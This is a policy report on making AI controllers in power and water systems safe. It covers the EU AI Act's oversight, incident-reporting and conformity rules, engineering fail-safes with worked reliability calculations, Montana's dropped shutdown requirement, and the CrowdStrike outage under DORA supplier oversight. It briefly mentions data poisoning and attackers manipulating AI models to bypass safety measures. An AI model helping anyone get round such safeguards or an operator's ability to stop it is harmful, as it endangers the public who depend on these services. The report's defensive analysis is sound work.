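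Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Staff must be able to ignore or override the controller's output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it "to a halt in a safe state" (Article 14(4)).

In a water network, stopping the pumps along with the AI could cut off the supply. A safer design might hold the pumps at a tested setting or switch them to a conventional controller. The Act leaves the provider to work out which state is safe.

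The rule on fail-safes is weak. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults. Providers *may* achieve this through redundancy, which *may* include "backup or fail-safe plans". A provider without a backup would not automatically be breaking the law, but it would need to show in some other way that its controller is resilient. The same article requires protection against attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

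### What the utility has to do

The utility has its own duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the controller, and put it in the charge of competent, trained people who have the authority to intervene. If the utility controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the controller's purpose. It must also tell its workers before using the controller in their workplace.

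If the utility has reason to think the controller may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the national authority, and suspend the controller's use. The pumps still have to run while it is suspended, but Article 26 does not require the utility to keep a manual system ready or practise using one. Other EU laws do require operators to plan for disruption.

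### Two days to report a disruption

The utility must tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, and then the authorities. The provider must file the formal report, and Article 73 normally gives it up to 15 days from when either company becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. It has only two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and fill in the details later.

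A short deadline makes sense if other utilities use the same controller, because their systems may have the same fault. The national authority has seven days to act on a report and must tell the Commission about the incident immediately. Meanwhile, the provider investigates its own product and must inform the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

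A disruption must be irreversible as well as serious to trigger the two-day deadline. This condition comes from the definition of a serious incident, and the European Commission's draft guidance on incident reporting (2025) repeats it. If engineers can repair a burst water main within a week, a provider might argue that the disruption was reversible. The provider would still have to report serious harm to people, property or the environment, but under the longer deadlines.

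Article 73 also makes an exception for providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, and requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that the Commission would apply this exception to critical infrastructure under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, which has its own reporting deadlines. So a utility that built its own controller would probably report an outage under NIS2 alone, but an outside software company that NIS2 does not cover would still have to meet the AI Act's deadline.

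### The provider checks its own work

Under Article 43, providers of infrastructure AI systems assess their own products before sale, through a procedure called internal control that doesn't require an independent engineer to examine the system. The provider's staff compare its quality management and technical documents with the Act's requirements. The provider then signs a declaration that the product complies and attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity.

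Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can need a check by a notified body, an outside organisation that certifies products. A recital of the Digital Omnibus confirms that this is still so. The original Act's preamble justifies the choice by citing product certifiers' limited experience with AI. That worry was reasonable in 2024, but it is a reason to train certifiers, and it does not make a company's assessment of its own water controller more reliable.

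Article 27 requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to assess how most Annex III systems would affect people's fundamental rights before using them. Infrastructure systems, listed in point 2, are exempt from this check too. Fewer rights may be at stake in a pumping station than in a welfare office, but they can still matter. If the controller saved water in a drought by repeatedly lowering the pressure in one poor district, Article 27 would not have required anyone to consider that beforehand.

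The controller will not appear in the EU's public database of high-risk AI either, because providers register infrastructure systems with national authorities. This may keep useful information from attackers, but it also prevents researchers from easily seeing how many utilities depend on the same product.

Officials therefore scrutinize a system mainly after it is sold. National authorities can demand documents, investigate and order a dangerous system off the market. When one company built both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, the Digital Omnibus assigns oversight to the Commission's AI Office, except for infrastructure, which stays with national authorities. A provider or deployer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures.

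Each EU country decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, which include many water utilities. The Act also gives a utility's customers no right to compensation, so a family made ill by contaminated water would have to claim under another law.

### When the utility becomes the provider

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, lists three ways a deployer can take on a provider's obligations after the sale: putting its own name on the controller, modifying it substantially, or using an AI system meant for something else for a high-risk purpose. For example, a utility that bought a general chatbot to answer staff questions and then connected it to the pumps would become a provider under Article 25. The utility would itself have to do the risk management, write the technical documents and assess the system.

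The utility would need information from the chatbot's developer to do any of this well. The Digital Omnibus strengthened the original provider's duty to help. Where relevant, the provider must supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing. Authorities can now fine companies that refuse.

A provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This is reasonable, because a chatbot company cannot prepare safety documents for every use a customer might invent. But it also lets a large AI company avoid the work by adding a sentence to its terms of use, while utilities go on experimenting with its product.

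The Act separately requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI model for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs. It is unclear how this would work if the utility had used the model against the supplier's terms.

### Separate rules for the most capable models

The high-risk rules apply to AI systems based on what they are used for. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which apply however customers use the models. Every developer of such a model has basic duties, mainly to document it and to help companies that build on it. Developers have further duties if their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning that the models' capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU.

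The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, according to the text archived by AGORA, a database of AI laws. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* notes that this reporting duty is separate from the one in Article 73.

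A water utility could fall into any of four situations:

| AI that the utility uses | High-risk system rules | Systemic-risk model rules |
|---|---|---|
| A leading chatbot model answers questions about bills | No | Yes, for the developer |
| The same model, adapted to control water pressure | Yes, for the company that adapted it and for the utility | Yes, for the developer |
| A small model trained only on pump data controls water pressure | Yes, for its provider and for the utility | No |
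| A small language model helps manage repair tickets | No | No |

Even in the last case, some lighter rules may apply, such as the basic duties for general-purpose models.

Neither set of rules fully protects the utility if it builds its controller on a leading model. The developer must look for dangers across the EU but need not test the model on that utility's pumps. The company that adapts the model must test it there but may know little about how the developer trained it. The systemic-risk duties in Article 55 also do not require the developer to keep its service running for customers who depend on it.

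Many developers can use a code of practice to show how they meet their duties. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says that companies following the code must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This makes it easier to find out who at the company was supposed to deal with a danger, though the company still chooses those people.

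The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. By November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute.

### The delay to December 2027

The Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules for infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028. The EU did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 73, but that article can have little effect on infrastructure until the rules that define a high-risk system apply.

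EU lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies meant to supervise companies and approve certifiers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that Europe's standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Without a standard, it has to work out for itself what "as resilient as possible" means for a pump controller, and may have to redo the work when the standard arrives.

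The Commission originally wanted to link the start date to the readiness of these standards and other tools. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the final law sets fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but slow work on standards no longer postpones the rules automatically, so many standards may still be unfinished when the rules start to apply in December 2027.

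Uuk reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act in November 2026. There is a good case for their position, because a provider can identify hazards, keep logs and build an override without standards, even though standards make compliance easier to prove. Utilities are already buying AI, and the people they serve bear the risk until the rules apply. The lack of national supervisors is a better reason for delay than the lack of standards, because rules that nobody enforces may put careful companies at a disadvantage.

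The treatment of older systems may matter more than the 16-month delay, and late standards do not explain it. A provider that lawfully sells even one unit of a controller before December 2027 can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but controllers designed for private utilities have no such deadline. A private water company could therefore install a new unit of an old controller in 2032, years after the standards were ready. The provider would also have a reason to avoid major safety improvements, since a significant redesign would bring the whole product under the Act.

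## Fail-safes for AI inside power and water systems

The EU's AI Act leaves companies to work out how an AI controller should reach a safe state, and Article 15 mentions backup plans only as an option. Engineers who design power stations and waterworks dealt with this problem long before AI. They assume that any controller will sometimes be wrong, so they surround it with other equipment that limits the damage. Most of that equipment also works when the controller is an AI, but the calculations behind it rest on assumptions that an AI can easily break.

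### How a pumping station fails safely

In an ordinary pumping station, a small industrial computer reads the pressure in the water main and sets the speed of the pumps. Its program contains upper and lower limits. If it still drives the pressure too high, a separate pressure switch cuts power to the pump, which engineers call a trip. The pump can run only while current flows through the switch, so a broken wire stops it too. If the trip also fails, a spring-loaded relief valve opens and lets water out before the pipe bursts. An elevated tank can supply the town for some hours while staff run a spare pump by hand.

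These devices don't have to detect why the controller was wrong. The switch, for example, reacts to pressure whether the error came from a programming mistake, a hacker or an AI.

In power networks, protective relays disconnect a line when its current becomes dangerous, but the electricity then flows through neighbouring lines and may overload them too. Switching off one part can therefore start a blackout, so grid engineers have to coordinate when relays trip and keep spare generating capacity ready.

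### What changes when the controller is an AI

An engineer can read a conventional controller's program and work out what it will do for any pressure reading. An AI controller learns its behaviour from data, so nobody can check it line by line.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the U.S. agency CISA wrote with partners in six other countries, lists problems with using AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. A model may become less accurate as the plant changes, or respond too slowly for real-time control. When it makes a mistake, engineers may be unable to trace the reason. Large language models can also invent plausible but false readings. The agencies conclude that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

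Emergencies are a particular worry. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI can handle the kinds of uncertainty that its training data represent statistically, but struggles with cascading failures, in which one breakdown causes the next. A pump controller trained on ten ordinary years, for example, may have no example of a flood that cuts the power and clogs the intakes on the same night. Sharma and Pursiainen want AI in infrastructure to have only bounded autonomy.

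Most of the AI uses that CISA described in late 2025 were modest. Operators used small predictive models close to the machinery to spot faults or estimate when a part would need repair, and used language models mostly in business offices. Some newer industrial controllers already ran small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads. An AI that sends commands is much more dangerous than one that only gives advice.

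### Limits on what the AI may command

The simplest protection is an ordinary program that sits between the AI and the pumps and rejects any command outside fixed limits. Choosing those limits is difficult. Closing a valve is normal, but closing it too quickly sends a pressure surge (water hammer) down the pipe, which can break a main. The limits have to cover how fast the AI may change settings and which commands it may combine. Engineers know many of the dangerous combinations from experience with human operators and conventional controllers, but an AI searching for ways to save energy may try combinations nobody has used, which is a reason to start it in a narrow operating range.

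An AI that only gives advice doesn't need a way to send commands. CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data to the AI without giving it a persistent connection into the plant's systems.

The agencies also advise operators to limit how much active control AI has without a "human in the loop", a person who approves or can stop its actions. This helps more with slow decisions, such as when to service a generator, than with fast ones, and the agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

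False alarms weaken human oversight further. Suppose an AI catches 99 percent of pump faults and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the days when a pump is healthy. If a pump develops a fault on one day in 10,000, only about one alarm in 100 is real. Staff who have responded to 99 false alarms may be slower to check the next one.

### Safety integrity levels

An independent trip does not depend on anyone's attention. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety equipment, grades such devices by how likely they are to fail when needed. The grades are called safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a trip that has to act no more than about once a year, they are:

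| Level | Chance that the trip fails when needed | Reduction in dangerous events |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The standard also sets requirements for how engineers design, build and maintain the device, so a low failure rate alone is not enough for a grade.

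Suppose an AI gives a dangerous command once in 10 years, and the utility will accept a burst main from this cause no more than once in 1,000 years. The trip must cut the risk at least a hundredfold, which calls for SIL 2. If the trip fails 0.5 percent of the time, the expected frequency of harm is

0.1 per year × 0.005 = 0.0005 per year

or once in 2,000 years, comfortably within the target.

The 0.5 percent figure depends on how often a crew tests the trip. A trip may sit idle for years, so a fault can stay hidden until someone tests it. If such a fault appears once in 100 years on average and the crew tests every year, each fault lasts about six months before the crew finds it. The trip is then out of order for half a year in every 100, or 0.5 percent of the time. If the crew tests only every five years, the trip is out of order 2.5 percent of the time, and harm occurs once in 400 years.

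### When the AI and the trip share a sensor

The calculation assumes that the AI's mistakes and the trip's failures are independent. But if both systems use the same pressure sensor and it sticks at a low reading, the AI keeps raising the pressure and the trip doesn't activate, which is called a common-cause failure.

If 10 percent of the AI's dangerous commands come from faults that also blind the trip, the trip can stop only commands in the other 90 percent:

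0.1 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.005) = 0.01045 per year

Harm now occurs about once every 96 years, roughly 20 times as often as before. The trip reduces the risk less than tenfold, which is too little even for SIL 1, although the trip itself has not got worse.

Buying better equipment does not necessarily solve this problem:

| Change to the shared-sensor design | Harm about once in |
|---|---|
| No change | 96 years |
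| Make the trip ten times as reliable | 100 years |
| Halve the AI's rate of dangerous commands | 191 years |
| Cut the shared faults from 10% to 1% | 669 years |
| Remove the shared faults completely | 2,000 years |

To meet the 1,000-year target, the utility would have to reduce the shared faults to about 0.5 percent. A second sensor is therefore a much better purchase than a more expensive trip. The second sensor should preferably be a different type from the first, because two identical sensors may freeze on the same night.

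An AI and its safeguards can share a network or a design tool as well as a sensor. If the trip's pressure limit is a setting on the same network, an intruder who takes over the AI may be able to change the limit too. CISA warns that attackers can manipulate AI data and models to bypass safety measures. A hard-wired switch that nobody can adjust remotely avoids that problem. If engineers use one AI model both to write the controller's limits and to review the trip's design, a single error could end up in both.

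The 10 percent figure is an illustration, and the figure for a real plant would be hard to estimate. If Sharma and Pursiainen are right, AI errors will cluster in abnormal conditions, and storms and floods also damage sensors. A trip might therefore pass every test in good weather but be least reliable when the AI is most likely to make errors.

Even a rate of one dangerous command in 10 years is hard to establish. By a standard statistical rule, a utility would need about 30 years of operation without a dangerous command to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no worse than that. It could collect the same evidence in a year from 30 similar stations, but only if that year included the full range of conditions. When the supplier replaces the model, the old record may no longer apply. The safest course is to assume a pessimistic error rate and spend most of the money on protection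 that does not depend on the AI.

### Testing before the AI takes control

Good results in a laboratory can be misleading. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes a tool from the software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alerts. The tool based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor had spotted the infection. A model that predicts pump failures could make the same mistake if its training data included repair orders.

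CISA recommends that operators introduce AI in stages, starting on equipment built for testing, then moving to more realistic set-ups that include real hardware, and only then trying it in the working plant. Operators can add a stage in which the AI makes recommendations from live data but controls nothing, so that engineers can compare its recommendations with what the staff did. This stage is safe, but it cannot fully show how the plant would have responded to the AI's commands.

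The guidance is less helpful on what an AI must achieve to pass. Its worked example is a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Success means 25 percent less downtime, 15 percent lower maintenance costs and a 10 percent improvement in equipment effectiveness. The only risk the example includes is replacing parts too early. It omits the more dangerous error of missing a failing generator and sets no limit on how often the AI may do so.

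Formal certification is not yet an adequate safeguard. The agencies say that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants.

### Running the plant without the AI

When an operator switches off a faulty AI, something else has to run the pumps. CISA wants every process that uses AI to be able to go back to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how badly the AI may perform before the plant switches over. A conventional controller is usually the better first fallback, since it can take over in seconds, while a person may need an hour to reach a remote station.

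Manual control is still necessary if the computers fail, and it depends on people who remember how to do it. Staff who rely heavily on AI may lose those skills, so the guidance recommends training them to check the AI against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or a machine's vibration, and adding AI failures to emergency plans.

A drill may reveal problems that a written plan leaves out. If a water utility turned off its AI for a day, it might discover that the manual valves had seized or that nobody on the night shift could balance the network. The first drill is best held on a quiet day with the AI ready to resume, because the drill itself could interrupt the supply. Later drills should also disable the communications link or the main sensor, since several things may fail at once in a real emergency.

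A manual fallback also needs enough staff. Six people may be able to run a dozen pumping stations by hand for a weekend, but not 200 stations. If a utility cuts staff because AI has made them unnecessary in normal times, its fallback shrinks even though its emergency plan hasn't changed.

### Guidance that nobody has to follow

CISA's advice is voluntary, and so are the next American guidelines, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. In April 2026, Sheh and Stanley announced in *Concept Note* that NIST would develop a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, a version of its general AI risk framework adapted to that field. They want it to help operators tell their suppliers exactly what they need.

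According to the note, infrastructure needs predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and "graceful degradation", where a system loses performance gradually instead of collapsing. Its examples include a robot whose fail-safe controller always responds in the same way to the same conditions, and a plant monitor that staff check for changes outside the conditions in which engineers have verified it. The note contains no failure rates or test procedures. A request in the finished profile for operators to list every component that an AI shares with its safeguards would be an important addition to the existing guidance.

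Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a December paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that there is little time to get fail-safes for AI in power and water systems right. They compare AI with the internet connections that utilities began to add in the 1990s. Utilities added those connections gradually and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues expect the stakes to be higher now. A faulty AI model at a bank might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, but a faulty control system at a utility could leave people without power or water.

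The comparison with the 1990s is persuasive about cost, because a second sensor or a manual valve is cheap to include when a utility is designing a station and expensive to add once the station is running. But an internet connection did not usually change how a controller operated a pump, and the main danger came from outsiders who broke in through the connection. An AI controller can cause damage without any attacker, so better cybersecurity alone will not be enough.

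Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI helps to manage the same grid that powers its data centres. This matters for fallback plans because a power cut could disable AI that a utility rents over the internet, just when the utility needs it to help restore power. The utility can avoid this dependence by keeping a conventional controller on site with its own power supply. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in.

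In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for stress tests of the systems that AI depends on, to see whether the failure of one component would spread.

In *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, the industry group OT Cyber Coalition argues that operational resilience, the ability to keep services running, should be a central aim of American AI security policy. The report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure, government and cybersecurity, and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. It focuses mainly on attackers who use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in industrial equipment. Hard-wired trips and manual controls would help against both those attackers and a utility's own faulty AI.

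### How Montana removed its shutdown requirement

Montana has gone slightly beyond voluntary guidance. State senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced a bill in January 2025 that mainly protected people's right to own and use computers without unnecessary government restrictions. It also contained a strong safety rule for AI that controls critical infrastructure. Legislators removed most of that rule before the bill became the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025).

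| | Bill as introduced | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any AI that controls a critical facility, wholly or partly | Only "critical" AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one |
| Switching the AI off | Operator must be able to return to human control within a reasonable time | No requirement |
| Running without AI | Operator must have a fallback and a redundancy plan | No requirement |
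| Testing | Operator must review the policy every year and test it | No requirement |
| Risk management policy | Must include the fallback and redundancy plan | Must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework; due after the AI is in use |
| Plans made under federal rules | No special treatment | Count as compliance |

The bill that the Montana Legislature first considered included a shutdown requirement, but it also required operators to consider the disruption a full shutdown might cause. This came close to good engineering practice, since shutting a system down is not always safe. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes the later change as a softening from a shutdown requirement to a risk management policy.

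The remaining duty has several weaknesses. An operator can connect an AI to its pumps first and write the policy later, although the first weeks may be the most dangerous. The act does not define a "consequential decision". It also excludes many systems that answer questions or make recommendations in ordinary language, if their terms of use forbid unlawful content. A chatbot that advises control-room staff might therefore be exempt. The act sets no penalty, and no official has to read the policy.

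The amendments may also make it harder for state agencies and local governments to add a stronger rule. Under the act, restrictions on computing must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI in critical infrastructure as an example of such an interest. The final version replaced that example with ensuring that the facility develops a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a county could still defend a shutdown requirement in court, but it could no longer cite shutdown as an example in the act, which would have been its best argument.

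Montana's Senate passed SB 212 by 50 votes to none and the House passed it by 61 to 38, according to LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025). The governor signed it on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). Both trackers still list the bill under a title that mentions "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", although it no longer requires them.

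### Should safety be the job of those who use AI?

The fail-safes described so far are mostly the responsibility of the utility and the engineers who equip it. Some researchers think most safety work belongs with them. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from how people deploy it, and recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. Its example is the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden stock market plunge in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that pause trading.

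A good practical argument for this view is that a model's developer cannot know the layout of every water network, while the utility knows which valve must never close quickly. Protection at the plant also works regardless of who made the AI. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues note that as training gets cheaper, more organisations can build powerful models, and governments will find it harder to control them all. Some developers will release models without safeguards, and users can cheaply remove the safeguards from others. For attacks on infrastructure, the measures they suggest include spare capacity and plans for rapid repair, which they want to complement limits on the models, not replace them.

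The essay's confidence also depends on its prediction that AI will spread slowly in safety-critical work, giving institutions time to adapt. Its evidence includes a review of about 50 uses of prediction software, most of which still relied on simple statistical methods. Those programs made decisions about individuals, such as whether someone might commit a crime, so they are weak evidence of how fast AI will spread in power and water systems. Pendleton and colleagues say AI is spreading at "breakneck speed" and already becoming essential to managing the grid. If they are right, utilities have much less time to adapt than the essay assumes.

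Another objection is that operators cannot inspect the models they rent, since a utility that uses a model over the internet normally sees only its answers. CISA warns that if suppliers are secretive, operators may not know about functions that connect to outside systems or change engineering procedures. Tools for explaining a model's decisions may help, but the agencies say it is an open question whether these tools are good enough for industrial control.

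Their main remedy is to write protections into contracts with suppliers. Operators should ask suppliers to disclose where a product uses AI and where the model runs, and to warn operators of any signs they find that the AI can give improper advice. Operators should also insist on being able to turn AI features off. A national grid company may get such terms, but a small water utility has too little leverage to insist on them.

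The objection applies to some safeguards more than others. A utility can install a pressure switch and train its staff without knowing how the model works, but it needs the supplier's help to judge how often the AI will make dangerous mistakes or whether an update has changed its behaviour. Utilities should therefore be responsible for containing the AI's errors, and suppliers should have to report known failures and give notice before they change a model. If suppliers owe this information only to customers powerful enough to demand it, the utilities with the fewest engineers will know the least about the AI they use.

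## When one supplier fails: the CrowdStrike outage and financial rules for critical suppliers

Airlines, banks and hospitals, like utilities, depend on suppliers whose products they cannot inspect. In July 2024 one such supplier, the security company CrowdStrike, accidentally crashed millions of their computers in little more than an hour. CrowdStrike's contracts limited what it owed its customers, so they bore most of the loss. Financial regulators in the European Union and Britain now inspect some critical suppliers directly, but by early December 2026 they had not designated as critical any company that specialises in AI models.

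### What the faulty update did

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of an attack. Falcon runs in the kernel, the innermost part of the Windows operating system, where it can monitor almost everything on the computer. But if Falcon crashes, the whole computer crashes too. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files with the information it needs to detect new attacks.

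The Hacker News (2024) traces the fault to a new type of file that had 21 inputs, when the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier files of this type never used the last input, so nobody noticed the mismatch. The file that CrowdStrike released on 19 July did use it, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read a value that wasn't there. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company had relied on tests from March. Its automatic checker also passed the file, because it was written on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs.

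CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then more than eight million computers had crashed. Many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* describes television stations going off air and hospitals cancelling appointments.

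A staged release would have prevented most of the crashes. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 percent of the machines first and waited an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since promised to release such files in stages and give customers more control over when they arrive. It also hired two outside firms to review Falcon's code, though a review before the outage would have been more useful.

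Estimates of the total loss are rough. uinat's unsigned *CrowdStrike Falcon outage retrospective 2024* (2025) puts it above $10 billion but does not explain how the figure was calculated. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, and expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of that.

### Contracts left the loss with the customers

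The outage hit Delta Air Lines harder than any other American airline. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights, and the news site 2LT reports that the outage disrupted travel for 1.4 million passengers. Delta says the outage cost it $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses, though it saved $50 million on fuel. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects the court either to find Delta's case weak or to cap the damages at a few million dollars. If the cap were $5 million, the damages would cover at most 1 percent of Delta's $500 million net loss from the outage.

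Delta is trying to get past the cap by accusing CrowdStrike of gross negligence, not just breach of contract, in a lawsuit it filed in Georgia in October 2024. Gross negligence in Georgia means failing to take even slight care, and courts are often reluctant to let a contract excuse carelessness that serious. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports Delta's allegations that CrowdStrike barely tested the update, did not release it in stages and installed it without Delta's knowledge or consent. According to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*, CrowdStrike replies that Delta had agreed to updates in its subscription contract. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated computer systems and its refusal to accept help.

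On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta proceed with its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) said Delta could pursue much of its lawsuit, but Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* said Ellerbe had thrown out the most serious allegations, including fraud, and that the contract would probably cap any damages. The ruling does not show that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, because at that stage a Georgia judge can dismiss a claim only if it is certain to fail.

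Meanwhile, Delta faces claims from its own passengers. The U.S. Department of Transportation classified the delays as "controllable" by the airline, and another judge allowed a class action over refunds to go ahead. Suing the supplier directly looks harder for individuals. In May 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld without giving reasons a ruling for CrowdStrike in two lawsuits that individuals had filed in Texas. An operator can therefore have to pay for a fault in a file that it neither wrote nor approved.

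A liability cap also weakens a supplier's incentive to be careful. Suppose staged releases cost a supplier $20 million a year and prevent an outage that has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year and would do $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so under the Learned Hand test the supplier clearly ought to pay for staged releases. But if its contracts cap its total liability at $500 million, it can expect to pay only $5 million a year in damages, so it would save money by skipping staged releases if lawsuits were its only concern. Fear of losing customers may still persuade it to take care, but less so if customers cannot easily leave.

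A hospital or small utility that rents an AI model is unlikely to get better terms than Delta, one of the world's largest airlines. It may also have less control over updates, because the model usually runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can change it for every customer at once. The same arrangement makes recovery easier, since the developer can restore the old version without anyone visiting eight million machines.

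### How the EU picks suppliers to inspect

Outside suppliers cause a third of technology failures in finance, according to the first annual report under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). The share may be higher in France. Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the French central bank, said in December 2026 that 60 percent of the major incidents reported there had a direct or indirect link to outside suppliers, according to the Czech news site První zprávy (2026, *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?*).

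DORA requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how three EU bodies, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, use these registers to find critical third parties. These are suppliers on which so many regulated firms depend that regulators oversee them directly. The authorities consider four things:

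1. how badly a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services;
2. how important the firms that rely on it are;
3. whether those firms use it for critical or important functions;
4. how easily they could replace it.

A supplier can object before the authorities make a final decision. It can also volunteer for designation by paying a €50,000 fee, according to EBA's *DORA oversight*. Volunteering might appeal to an AI developer with many bank customers, if those customers would accept one official inspection in place of some of their own.

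The authorities named the first 19 suppliers in November 2025. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as IBM, Oracle, SAP, Bloomberg and several telecoms companies. The authorities update the list every year, but První zprávy reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are still not on it. Some AI models may still come under DORA indirectly, because Google sells its own models through its cloud business and banks can rent other developers' models through Amazon and Microsoft. Inspectors can check whether such a service will stay available, but they may learn little about how an outside developer tests a new version of its model.

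CrowdStrike is not on the list either. A-Team Insight complains more broadly that some of the most disruptive incidents in capital markets came from suppliers the authorities had not designated. The fourth criterion may partly explain this. A bank can replace its security software over several months, so the supplier may look easy to substitute, but that does not help the bank when all its computers crash at once. Regulators should also ask how much damage a supplier could do before anyone could react. By that measure, a company that can change the software on millions of machines within an hour deserves attention even if it has many competitors.

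### What the inspectors can do

Each designated supplier has a lead overseer, one of the three EU authorities, with a team that includes staff from national regulators. The overseer can recommend changes, and it can demand documents, question staff and inspect premises without the supplier's permission, which an auditor hired by the supplier would need. According to *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026), overseers' control over American companies may be limited because some designated firms are European subsidiaries, and many important decisions may be made at US headquarters.

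A supplier that refuses to cooperate faces a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, the sums are:

€36.5 billion ÷ 365 = €100 million turnover per day

1% × €100 million = €1 million penalty per day

€1 million × 180 days = €180 million at most

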